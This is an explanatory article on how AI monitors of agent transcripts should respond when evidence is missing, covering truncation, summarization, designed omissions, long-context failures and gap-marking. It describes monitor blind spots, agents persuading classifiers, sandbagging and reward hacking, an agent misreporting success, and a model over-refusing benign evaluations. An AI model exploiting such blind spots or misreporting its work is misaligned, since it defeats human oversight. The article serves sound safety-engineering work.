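# Fail-closed design for AI monitors that receive incomplete context

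## What an AI monitor does and what failing closed means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands, send messages or make payments. An AI monitor is a language model that reads the record of an agent's work and judges whether the work is harmful or unauthorized. The record, also called the transcript, holds whatever the surrounding software logged: the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (such as requests to run a command or open a page), the results of those calls, and the agent's own text. In security engineering, a system fails closed if it withholds permission when a check cannot finish, and fails open if it grants permission anyway. Monitors often receive incomplete records, and it is not obvious what a monitor should return when it lacks information relevant to its verdict.

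Companies give this job to models largely because there is too much activity for people to read. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or executing transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. They expect AI monitoring to handle that volume better, though it would need considerable computing power, and they note that a person still has to review whatever the monitor flags. The harm from a late detection depends on the action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, sent messages and deleted data as irreversible. In those cases it matters most whether the monitor reads the record before or after the action.

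### Gating an action, reviewing a session

A gating monitor checks an agent's requested action before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has such a gate in its "auto mode", which Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* describes. Claude Code first applies any rules that the user has written, then allows read-only actions and most file edits inside the project folder. It sends nearly everything else to a separate model, the classifier, along with part of the transcript. The classifier sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. Anthropic removes tool results so that hostile text on a web page cannot reach the classifier and sway it. This is a designed omission, meaning material that the builders always withhold on purpose, as opposed to an unplanned gap.

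Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes how the classifier decides whether an action runs. A fast first pass answers yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the model reads the same input again and reasons before answering. If the action is still blocked, the agent receives the denial and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

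Other gates differ in what they read and return. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's screen, reads the original instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, and returns "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe". The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) follow fixed rules and can pass a call, block it or send back a correction. If the agent runs out of retries, the guardrails alert a person and forward the complete interaction history. The complete history is important because a person who receives only an excerpt may be no better placed to decide than the guardrail was.

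An offline monitor reads the transcript after a session has ended, so it can't block an action such as deleting a file. *Classifier Context Rot* tested several models with a prompt similar to the one Anthropic uses for automated offline monitoring. The prompt lists kinds of harmful behavior, supplies the transcript, and requires an answer that begins with "true" or "false". A "true" can start an investigation or a repair.

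Claude Code also does a small review of this kind within a session. When a subagent (a helper to which the main agent has delegated a task) finishes, the classifier checks its work and its report. If the classifier flags either, Claude Code still delivers the report, but with a security warning at the top. If the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code delivers the report with a note to verify the work. Claude Code does fail closed on pending actions, which it denies when the classifier returns no usable verdict.

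### Length limits and error rates

A context window is the largest amount of text that a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In March 2026, Willison recorded in *20 posts tagged “long-context”* that windows of one million tokens had become generally available for two of Anthropic's models. *Classifier Context Rot* reports that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, so a single long session can take up much of even a large window. To save money and time, a developer may also send less than the window allows.

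Software can make a long record fit by truncation, which removes part of it, or by summarization (called "compaction" in coding agents), which replaces part of it with a shorter description. Either can leave a gap, meaning evidence that belongs to the record but is missing from what the monitor reads. Gaps also have other causes, such as logs that nobody kept.

Two rates describe how well a monitor does. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks or flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that it clears. In its engineering post, Anthropic gives a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The 17% is a rough figure because there were so few cases.

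The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, and it affects how likely a block is to be a mistake. Suppose 10,000 actions reach a gate with those error rates and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. The gate stops about 8 of the harmful actions and about 40 harmless ones, so roughly five in six blocks are mistakes. If 100 of the 10,000 are harmful, the same gate stops about 83 of them and about 40 harmless ones, so only about a third of its blocks are mistakes.

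### Fail-safe defaults and door locks

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, is the standard source for refusing by default. It sets out eight design principles for mechanisms that guard stored information. Levchenko (2017) reprints the page in *Principles*, a set of slides for a university security course. One of the eight, which the paper credits to E. Glaser in 1965, is called "fail-safe defaults": "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, a system should deny access unless a listed condition permits it.

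Saltzer and Schroeder give two reasons for denying access unless it is explicitly permitted. First, the designers of a large system will think some objects through badly, and it is safer if nobody can reach those objects than if everybody can. Second, a fault in a mechanism that grants permission tends to keep out someone who should have access, and people notice that quickly. A fault in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which "may go unnoticed in normal use".

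The argument about noticing errors applies almost unchanged to a gating monitor. When a wrongful block keeps an agent from finishing its task, the agent reports the problem to the user. Nobody notices a wrongly permitted deletion until they need the file. The argument applies less well to review after the session, because a wrongful flag is noticed only if somebody reads the flags carefully.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "fail safe" to mean something close to the opposite of failing closed. In its glossary, *fail safe* means that a failing system prevents damage to data, property and life, even if security suffers. *Fail secure* means that the system keeps its secure state, even if the failure does damage. Failing closed corresponds to "fail secure", and so does the refusal that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind.

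Door locks show why the two can differ. Greene explains in *Fail Safe Fail Secure*, a lock manufacturer's guide, that when the power goes out, a fail-safe lock is open and a fail-secure lock is shut. A shut lock can kill people if the door is the only way out of a burning building. An open lock on a drug store invites theft, and The Construction Specifier's *Fail safe vs. fail secure* asks whether a building should be open to anyone whenever the power fails. Neither setting is safe in itself, so the right default depends on which error would be worse at that door.

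Builders can often avoid the dilemma. Greene points out that the two terms describe the outside of the door, and that most products of either kind let people leave. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside escape. However, NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) mentions high-security rooms where the door may also lock from the inside. Fire safety also doesn't always call for an open door. Locksmith Ledger's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure* says that electric strikes on fire doors must be fail secure, because the door has to stay latched to hold back smoke and flames.

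*AuthGuard-R* (2026) makes the same division for robots that take orders from a language model. Its gate rejects ordinary actions if a signature is invalid, information about the robot's state is out of date, or the checking software crashes. A short list of emergency actions can be approved in advance, including stopping all motion, releasing a dangerous force and calling for human help. Without that approval, a crash in the checking software would block an emergency stop and could put people in danger.

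### No answer, and an answer from partial evidence

Software can easily detect when a monitor has returned nothing. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a guard that must return "Allow" or "Block" in a fixed format before each tool call. If the response is malformed, or the guard crashes or times out, the tool call does not go ahead, so the guard fails closed in the standard sense.

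The same guard reads the original request and at most 20 earlier steps. Suppose the agent is at step 50, and something that happened at step 12 shows that the proposed action is forbidden. The guard reads steps 30 to 49, finds nothing wrong, and returns a well-formed "Allow" on time. No error has occurred, so the fail-closed rule is not triggered. This is a harder problem than a monitor that doesn't respond, because nothing in the output shows that the check was incomplete.

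*Look Before You Leap* (2026) makes a similar point about agents' own mistakes. Rolling back a bad action helps only when an error is detected, and an action can go to the wrong target without producing one. It proposes running a lightweight mechanical check before the action and letting the agent abstain, though the system then acts in fewer cases.

Better instructions do not make up for missing evidence either. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares judges that check each step of an agent's work with one that reads only the final reply and is told not to treat unseen steps as evidence of failure. That instruction is sensible, because without it the judge might well flag everything. But some faults don't change the final reply, and a judge that reads only the reply can't detect them, however it is instructed.

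### The deleted backup

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a server and, early in the session, writes a message about last month's backup. Hours later the agent deletes that backup. By then the software has truncated the record to fit a length limit, which removed the message. The monitor reads the original request, the recent tool calls and the deletion, but it can't determine from these whether the user had said the backup could go or had said to leave it alone.

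If everything else in the session is the same, the two histories leave the monitor with identical text, and no amount of intelligence will tell them apart. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the general bound. Call the distribution of records from harmless cases P₀ and from harmful cases P₁. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the harmless cases that the monitor approves and the harmful cases that it blocks. For any monitor that reads a single record,

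balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two distributions are the same to 1 when they do not overlap at all. In the backup example TV is 0, and the best possible score is 50%, the same as a coin toss. Put in terms of error rates, the miss rate and the false positive rate must add up to 100%. A monitor that clears every such deletion misses all the forbidden ones, a monitor that flags every such deletion accuses all the obedient agents, and anything in between trades one error for the other, point for point.

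Real gaps are probably easier to handle than this, because a permission or a refusal usually leaves traces elsewhere, such as a later question from the agent or a remark from the user. TV is then above 0, and a careful monitor can use those traces as evidence.

Xu also tested models on cases that provably could not be decided from the record, and offered them a "cannot verify" answer. The models gave that answer 12.6% of the time on average. With the same evidence missing, different models made opposite errors. The small Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the violations, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless cases. These are old models, and the task was an artificial one about leaked personal data, so the percentages may not carry over to current monitors.

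When context is missing, a monitor's default rules determine whether it wrongly allows an action or wrongly blocks one. Claude Code lets an agent push code to the repository it is working in unless the user has said not to. The classifier looks for that instruction in the transcript at every check, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that such a boundary "can be lost if context compaction removes the message that stated it". The default then applies again and the push can go through. By contrast, the classifier blocks the deletion of a stored resource that the agent did not create, unless the user has named that resource. If a message forbidding the deletion is lost, the classifier still blocks it. If a message permitting it is lost, the classifier blocks it wrongly, but the user will see the block. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic advises writing a deny rule, which does not depend on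 what remains in the transcript.

A monitor given the truncated record can respond in four ways. It can clear the deletion, returning a benign verdict so that the action or session passes. It can abstain, returning no verdict because the evidence does not support one. It can escalate, sending the case to a person or a stronger reviewer who may be able to recover the missing message. Or it can flag the deletion as suspicious, which is a claim about harm and needs more evidence than the fact that something is missing.

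Which of these is best depends on how likely and how harmful each error would be. Failing closed determines only whether an action may proceed, so it leaves the monitor's verdict open. A gate can hold the deletion while the monitor abstains, without anyone accusing the agent of wrongdoing. If the user had in fact agreed, the result is a delay and a question. But people tire of answering questions, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. After the session, there is no permission left to withhold, so failing closed can at most mean that the session does not count as cleared until somebody finds out what the user wrote.

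## How evidence goes missing from a monitor's record

In the case of the deleted backup, truncation removed the one message that would have settled the matter. The monitor could also have missed that message because software summarized it, because the monitor's builders withheld it on purpose, or because nobody logged it or fetched it from storage. These causes differ in what information they remove and in whether the monitor could tell from its input that anything was missing.

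### Truncation

Truncating software removes text by position or length, regardless of meaning. It may keep only the latest entries, remove the middle and keep both ends, or shorten each entry separately. *StopLoss* (2026), which trains a small monitor to predict when an agent's run is going to fail, does all three. The monitor reads at most the last three steps. The software cuts each action (the agent's reasoning and commands) to 700 characters and each result to 900. If the total still exceeds 1,600 tokens, the software removes text from the middle and marks where it did so.

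Truncation leaves the remaining text verbatim, but a cut in the wrong place can change its meaning. Suppose the user wrote that the agent could delete last month's backup, but only after the user had made a second copy. If the software cuts the message after the first clause, the monitor sees the permission without its condition.

When whole entries are cut from the middle of a transcript, there may be no visible break like the one left by a cut in mid-sentence. The transcript runs straight from the user's request to the recent commands, and every remaining entry is intact. There are sometimes clues that something is missing, such as a result with no matching command, but a model may not notice them.

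### Summarization

Evidence can go missing when a model summarizes a record. According to *Context modification as a negative alignment tax*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the usual way to handle an agent's conversation that has grown too long is to summarize it and throw away the original. The post reports that Claude Code does this at 95% of capacity, and that a single pass determines what is kept and often drops nuances and contextual details.

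A summarizer may well keep the message about the backup because it looks relevant, whereas truncation would have dropped it because of its position. But the summarizer might also change the message's meaning, for example by writing "User approved removing old backups" when the user had approved deleting only last year's backups. The monitor then receives a false permission, which is arguably worse than a truncated record with the permission missing. If the agent's own model wrote the summary, the monitor also depends on the system it is checking for its evidence.

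A label can mark a passage as a summary, but neither the label nor the summary shows what was left out. Someone can find that out only by checking the original, if the software kept a copy. The agent needs the summary because its context window is limited, but the monitor could in principle read the full log or look things up in it.

### Designed omission

Anthropic withholds both tool results and the agent's own messages from Claude Code's classifier. Otherwise, the agent's messages could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by stating that the user had approved an action earlier or that a target belonged to the agent.

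Because this loss is the same in every case, the builders can plan for it. They can list the absent material in the monitor's instructions, so the monitor doesn't treat its absence as an accident. They can also give the material to a different check. Anthropic does this with tool results. A separate probe scans them for hostile instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any.

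Some evidence is still lost. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up. Anthropic accepts this loss in return for protection against hostile text.

In the backup example, Anthropic's filter would do less damage than truncation did. It would keep the user's message, so the classifier could check whether the agent was allowed to delete last month's backup. But it would remove the directory listing that shows which file that backup is. If the agent had misread the listing and was about to delete the wrong file, the command might still look authorized.

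### Evidence that nobody collected or fetched

Some evidence never enters the record. For example, a user may approve a deletion by phone, or in a chat program that the logging software doesn't cover. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a long research run in which a human operator sent the agent 57 messages over Telegram. The review software had access to those messages, but a log of only the agent's commands would have lacked all of them without looking incomplete.

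In the same run, the main agent delegated work to subagents 79 times, and the subagents accounted for 89% of almost 13 million tokens. A monitor that read only the main agent's transcript would have missed nearly all of that work. *Transect*'s built-in labels for subagents are based on the main agent's instructions, but Pilditch and colleagues warn that a subagent may have done something else.

When a monitor reads only a subagent's transcript, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks fully authorized. If the main agent told a subagent to delete the backup, the transcript would show an order to delete it, whether or not the user had asked for that. Anthropic therefore also runs its classifier when the main agent delegates a task, because the classifier can still compare the task with what the user wrote.

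Logs may also lack the agent's reasoning, which can matter much more for detecting some behaviors than others. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) reports that monitors needed access to the reasoning to detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but access made little difference for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). METR suspects this is because a reward hack has to appear in what the agent produces, such as its code, while sandbagging often doesn't. The dataset has few natural examples of either behavior, and METR thinks some sandbagging leaves no trace in any transcript.

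In other cases the evidence exists but nobody has looked at it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a task that ended with checking the connection to an outside service. The check passed, and the agent reported success. But the operation record showed that the software had reused a saved response and made no live request. When the agent worked with a review tool that directed it to such records, it found the reused response and corrected its claim. The researchers ran each version only once, so this is an illustration rather than a measurement.

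Software can often detect that a monitor hasn't opened a file by comparing what is in storage with what the monitor has read. This comparison can't reveal evidence that nobody collected. For example, if the user approved a deletion by phone, the record will pass every completeness check even though the approval is missing, and the only way to find out about it is to ask the user.

### Why the whole record is not a full remedy

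Sending the monitor everything cannot recover evidence that nobody collected, and it lets hostile text from web pages back in. It also gives the monitor much more to read, and models get worse at reading as the text gets longer.

Fabien Roger's *Classifier Context Rot* is the most direct test of whether monitors miss evidence in long transcripts. Earlier benchmarks for monitors rarely included transcripts above 100,000 tokens, though many real coding sessions are far longer. The paper tested Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1. According to PulseAugur's *AI models fail to detect danger in long transcripts*, a machine-written summary of the paper, all three missed subtly dangerous actions "much more frequently" in transcripts of more than 800,000 tokens than in shorter ones. The summary gives no rates, so it doesn't show how large the effect is. It also says that better prompting recovers part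 of the loss and that more training is probably necessary for the rest. Stronger models released since then may do better.

A monitor can miss evidence that is in its record. The user's message forbidding a deletion could be in the monitor's input, 700,000 tokens before the deletion, and the monitor could still approve the deletion. A rule that fails closed on missing evidence would not trigger, because the message is present.

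Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, also found that performance fell as inputs grew, often unevenly, even on tasks kept simple to isolate the effect of length. Sun and colleagues measured how often a monitor pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in real coding sessions. Averaged over three models, the rate fell from 66.7% in the shortest third of sessions to 42.2% in the longest third. The long sessions were different sessions, though, so they may have been harder for other reasons.

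Length can also make a monitor too suspicious. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, used a task in which an agent reads a user's emails to find out what she owes her friends and then pays them. They padded the transcripts with harmless searches, up to more than 50,000 tokens, and built them in pairs that differed only in whether the agent broke a rule. In one kind of violation the payee's address was off by a letter. In another, the agent split a prohibited transfer into several small ones. The monitor gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and the measure of success was the suspicion gap,

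Δ = μ(malicious) − μ(benign)

where μ is the mean score. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the gap shrank to nearly zero in the longest transcripts. Above 30,000 tokens, standard monitors sometimes gave the harmless transcripts the higher scores. So an overloaded monitor might clear a forbidden deletion or accuse an obedient agent, and it is hard to say in advance which.

Xu found a similar cost in monitors of a different kind, which run the same request twice and look for differences that would reveal a leak of another customer's data. A monitor that compared only the requested item flagged 0.9% of clean traffic, but missed 98.6% of the leaks that appeared elsewhere in the response. A monitor that compared everything caught 90.4% of those leaks and flagged 75.7% of clean traffic. The reason is that every extra part of the response can vary harmlessly. If there are s parts and each varies with probability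 q, independently of the others, a rule that flags any difference has a false positive rate of

1 − (1 − q)^s

With q at 5% and 20 parts, that is already 64%.

### Shorter inputs that work better

Anthropic compared several inputs for Claude Code's classifier before choosing user messages and tool calls. The classifier did worse on a test set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and exposes the classifier to less of the agent's framing. The test set was small, so a small difference could be chance.

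Anthropic also tried giving the classifier only the tool calls. This version had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. This fits the backup example, where a classifier that can't see the user's messages blocks permitted and forbidden deletions alike.

Yang and colleagues got better results by splitting the work between two models. The first reads the full transcript and lists the relevant facts in a structured ledger, without judging them. The second reads only the ledger and gives the suspicion score. In transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens, this widened the gap from about 0 to more than 1.5 for most of the violations they tested. In the backup example, the ledger would put the user's instruction about last month's backup next to the command that deleted it, however far apart they were in the transcript.

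It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the shorter input. The ledger method's first model had a separate prompt for each kind of violation, which hinted at what to look for, while the ordinary monitor had one general prompt about suspicious behavior. In one of Xu's experiments, naming what to check was enough to raise the average balanced accuracy of nine models from 58.9% to 83.8%, with no change in the evidence. The weakest of the seven Claude models that Yang and colleagues tested also gained little on the harder violations.

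A ledger is also a summary and can lose evidence in the same way. When the agent had split up a large transfer, the ledger's neutral wording sometimes hid the pattern, and the second model gave scores that were too low. However, the neutral wording also avoided refusals. When asked directly about split payments, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to evaluate between 80% and 100% of the transcripts, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help with money laundering.

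One could also cut the transcript into pieces and check each piece separately. *Using chunked monitoring to detect deception*, another LessWrong post, explains that this can miss deceptive intent spread over several messages that each look harmless. Each piece is also a truncated record, and the piece that contains the deletion may not contain the user's message. Carrying a little selected information forward may help more than carrying all of it. Xu cites Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026), who studied attacks spread over several code changes. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes did substantially better than monitors that only saw more history. As part of a group of monitors, it cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped from 93% to 47%.

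An omission is not in itself a defect. Anthropic deliberately removes a great deal from the record before Claude Code's classifier reads it, and the classifier appears to perform better as a result. A rule that withheld permission whenever anything was missing would block every action the classifier reviews.

A workable fail-closed rule has to respond to unplanned gaps that could change the verdict. Whether a gap could do so depends on the action. A gap that might contain a user message matters a lot for deleting a backup, because the user may have permitted or forbidden the deletion, but it hardly matters for listing the files in a folder, which is usually harmless whatever the user wrote. Planned omissions can matter too, as the example of job abc123 shows, but the builders have to deal with those beforehand, through other checks and the default rules.

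### Failures of access and failures of judgment

A monitor can fail because it never received the evidence or because it misjudged the evidence it had. Sun and colleagues separated these two causes in an audit of three models. The monitors had to find choices a coding agent had made that the user ought to check. In the first of three tasks, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from task descriptions, and the monitor had to find what the descriptions no longer covered. In the second, they made 500 code changes that broke documented behavior but still passed the existing tests. The third used 100 real sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done, and the monitor read only what came before the objection.

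The monitors worked from an organized selection of the evidence, which could leave something out. For each failure, Sun and colleagues checked what the monitor had received and attributed the failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. The table gives their counts, which for changed code include only failures to find the right place.

| Task | Monitor | Failures | Needed file not selected | Content left out of the view | Misjudged with the evidence in view |
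|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted requirements | GPT-5.6 Luna | 362 | 31 | 37 | 294 |
| Deleted requirements | Kimi K3 | 258 | 31 | 31 | 196 |
| Deleted requirements | GLM-5.3 | 273 | 29 | 42 | 202 |
| Changed code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 221 | 19 | 32 | 170 |
| Changed code | Kimi K3 | 139 | 11 | 26 | 102 |
| Changed code | GLM-5.3 | 111 | 7 | 27 | 77 |
| User objections | GPT-5.6 Luna | 59 | does not apply | 0 | 59 |
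| User objections | Kimi K3 | 57 | does not apply | 0 | 57 |
| User objections | GLM-5.3 | 55 | does not apply | 0 | 55 |

The failures total 1,535. In 323 of them (21%), the monitor lacked evidence it needed. The other 1,212 (79%) were judgment failures, in which the monitor had the evidence in view. A language model graded the monitors' answers, and when a second model graded them, the share of judgment failures was 80%.

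These figures don't show that gaps are rare in practice. In all three tasks the evidence existed somewhere within the monitor's reach, so the audit could not count evidence that nobody had collected. The inputs were also short, averaging about 23,000 tokens in the first two tasks and 54,000 in the third, well below the length at which most software would have to truncate them. The audit does show that monitors make many mistakes that better access to evidence would not fix. It may even overstate the benefit of better access, because a monitor that lacked a file might have misjudged it even with access to it.

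Anthropic found a similar problem in its own classifier. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognized the dangerous action but wrongly treated something the user wrote as consent. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the existing history, and the classifier treats the request as permission to do so.

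Xu tested the evidence and the rule for using it separately. The monitor had to decide whether an assistant had given a user that user's own personal data or somebody else's. Models that received the true stored value but no rule for using it averaged 68.2% balanced accuracy. With both the value and an explicit rule for comparing it, all six models scored 100%. Xu also gave models the rule without the evidence and told them to imagine what a second run would have produced. They averaged 50.4%, about chance, and their guesses matched the real result 1.2% of the time. This suggests that a monitor can't make up for missing evidence by guessing what it was. If the backup message is missing, somebody has to fetch it, and the monitor must still judge whether "you can clear out old backups" covers last month's.

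### How software can record a loss

When software removes part of a record, it still has the removed text at hand and can easily leave some trace of it.

The simplest trace is a number on each event. Suppose the backup session has 400 logged events and the user's message is event 31. A monitor that receives event 1 and events 301 to 400 can work out that 299 events are missing. *StopLoss* uses a basic version of this, in which the monitor's input begins with the number of steps the agent has run, followed by at most the last three steps. Numbering reveals a loss in the middle of a record, but it reveals a loss at the end only if the software also supplies the total. It doesn't reveal events that were never logged, or events that the software removed before numbering the rest. Event numbers also don't show how much time passed between events. The turns on *Transect*'s timeline, for example,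 give the order of the agent's outputs, but the time between them can vary.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. Changing even one character gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long text from its hash. If the software stores a hash of the removed span, a reviewer who later finds a copy can confirm that it matches the original. If each log entry also contains the hash of the entry before it, deleting or altering an entry leaves a mismatch. However, a person who controls the whole log can recompute the hashes to hide the change, unless someone else holds a copy of the latest one. The monitor also can't learn what a text meant from its hash, so with only the hash of the backup message, it can't distinguish a permission from a refusal.

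A gap marker is a label that shows where software removed something. Gap markers are useful only if the software adds one every time it makes a cut. *StopLoss* guards against an unmarked second cut. If an input is still too long after the first, marked cut, the software rejects it instead of truncating it again.

A marker shows that text was removed, but not whether that text mattered. The 299 missing events might all be test output, or they might include the user's refusal. Software can reduce this uncertainty by listing the kinds of material it removed. From "298 tool results and 1 user message removed", the monitor can tell that it hasn't read something the user wrote, which is a good reason to get that message before allowing a deletion. If the marker lists only tool results, the gap matters much less for deciding whether the user gave permission, though the missing results could still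 include the directory listing.

For summaries, the equivalent is a link from each statement to its source, which works only if the software kept the original. Sun and colleagues' method gives every piece of evidence an identifier and keeps its original content and location. *Transect* logs each compaction as an event, including eight in the research run, and lets a reviewer trace any label or event back to the turns behind it. A monitor that reads "user approved removing old backups" could follow the link to the user's message and find that the user approved removing only last year's.

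Links from a summary to the original entries can expose a false statement but not an omission, because a skipped message has no statement in the summary to carry a link. Software can find omissions by listing the original entries that no part of the summary cites. If event 31 is on that list and is a user message, the monitor can read it before the backup is gone.

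## Whether language models notice missing evidence and can be trained to

Suppose the software marks what it cut from the backup session, so the monitor's input lists 298 removed tool results and one removed user message. To respond well, the monitor must notice that something is missing, judge whether the missing text could change the verdict, and, if it could, withhold the verdict instead of returning the likelier one. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it may remark in its reasoning that a user message is missing and still clear the deletion.

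Most experiments on these abilities use question answering, in which a model reads some text and answers a question about it. Xu's test of whether models would answer "cannot verify" is closer to monitoring. Agents' records are usually longer than the texts in question answering, and a later message can cancel an earlier one. Both differences probably make monitoring harder.

### Noticing that something is absent

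*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice missing text in a very easy setting. Each model received a complete document and a copy with about 10% of the lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and sets of code changes from GitHub, and the input averaged only 5,000 tokens. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of listed lines that were missing) and recall (the share of missing lines that the model listed), so a model can't score well by listing the whole document.

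Of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with an average of 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%. GPT-4o scored 42.0% and Mixtral-8x7B 14.7%. Code changes, the material most like a coding agent's record, were the hardest, and no model scored above 40.0% on them. Comparing two documents wasn't the difficulty, since the three models tested on inserted foreign lines instead of deleted lines scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes.

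Models tended to score lower when fewer lines were missing, so they may have trouble noticing that a record lacks a single user message. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only 7.9% on average. Models that reasoned wrote about 8,000 extra tokens, which was longer than the input.

In a further test, the researchers put either a row of underlines or the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted a line. These markers helped much more. The table gives the average F1 in percent.

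| Model | No marker | Row of underlines | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the pieces of its input against each other. Deleted text leaves nothing to attend to unless a marker takes its place. The experiment doesn't settle this, because markers also make the task easier by showing where each missing line was, so the model only has to look up that place in the original. Whatever the cause, all three models did better with the marker in words than with the underlines.

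A monitor usually has only the cut copy, so its task is harder than that of these models, which also had the original. The software that made the cut has both versions, and Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve their task. It therefore makes sense for software to detect and mark what is missing, and for the model to judge whether it matters.

The models in this test are old, and newer ones may score far higher. Fu and colleagues warn that even a model that solved the benchmark might fail to notice subtler absences, such as a missing step in an argument. A comparable absence in an agent's record would be a question to the user with no reply.

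### Judging whether enough is left

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. A model can apply this definition while a system is running, because doing so doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Ambiguity can make a text insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille would settle it.

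The researchers tested models as raters of sufficiency on 115 pairs of questions and texts that people had labeled. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the labels 93% of the time when given instructions and one worked example, which is about eight mistakes, and 87% of the time without the example. Simply checking whether the known correct answer appeared in the text matched the labels 81% of the time, so judging whether a text is sufficient takes more than checking whether it contains the answer.

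This is a good result for a 2024 model, but it may not hold for permissions. Another rater, FLAMe, had a small context window, so Joren and colleagues split each text into 1,600-token pieces and counted the text as sufficient if any piece was. That works for a question such as where somebody was born, which one sentence can answer, but it would not work for the backup, because the user may give permission in one piece and withdraw it in another.

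The definition has the same weakness. Suppose the user permits the deletion in event 12 and withdraws the permission in event 31, which the software has removed. A plausible verdict follows from the remaining text, so the record counts as sufficient, and the verdict is wrong. A monitor needs a stricter test that considers what might be in the gap. Let r be the text that the monitor can read, g the missing text, and V(r, g) the correct verdict on the whole record. The record is sufficient if

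V(r, g) = V(r, g′) for all plausible g and g′

The test is met when nothing that could plausibly be in the gap would change the verdict. Taken literally, it would rule out a verdict whenever a user message was missing, since any message might contain a withdrawal. So the monitor has to estimate how likely the gap is to change the verdict, and the developer has to decide how large a chance to accept.

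A record can also be enough to decide one part of a verdict but not another, for example by showing that the agent was allowed to delete a backup but not whether it deleted the right one. Sufficiency ratings are often just yes or no. The Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (Zhang and Wu, 2026), as described in Mohammadi's *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), instead grades evidence on five levels, including partial support from which a model can still infer the answer. Zhang and Wu found that models answer too readily when the evidence conflicts.

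Mohammadi's small pilot study has 30 cases, each with a three-part question and reference material that covers one, two or all three parts. Mohammadi scored each part separately. When instructed to use only the material, the models rarely added new facts, but they sometimes overstated its claims, as when one answer turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into an unqualified "no".

A monitor with this habit might read "you can clear out some old backups" as permission to delete all of them. Anthropic found a similar misreading of consent in Claude Code's classifier. The error is also hard to catch. In the last hand check of 30 parts, Mohammadi agreed with one judging model on 20 and with a stronger one on 22. Most of the disagreements were about added or strengthened claims.

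### Withholding the verdict

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how often 20 models abstain when they should, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions across 20 datasets. Some of these questions lack a necessary detail, such as one that asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. A response counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. Even by this generous standard, most models did badly on most datasets, and in the Llama family, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

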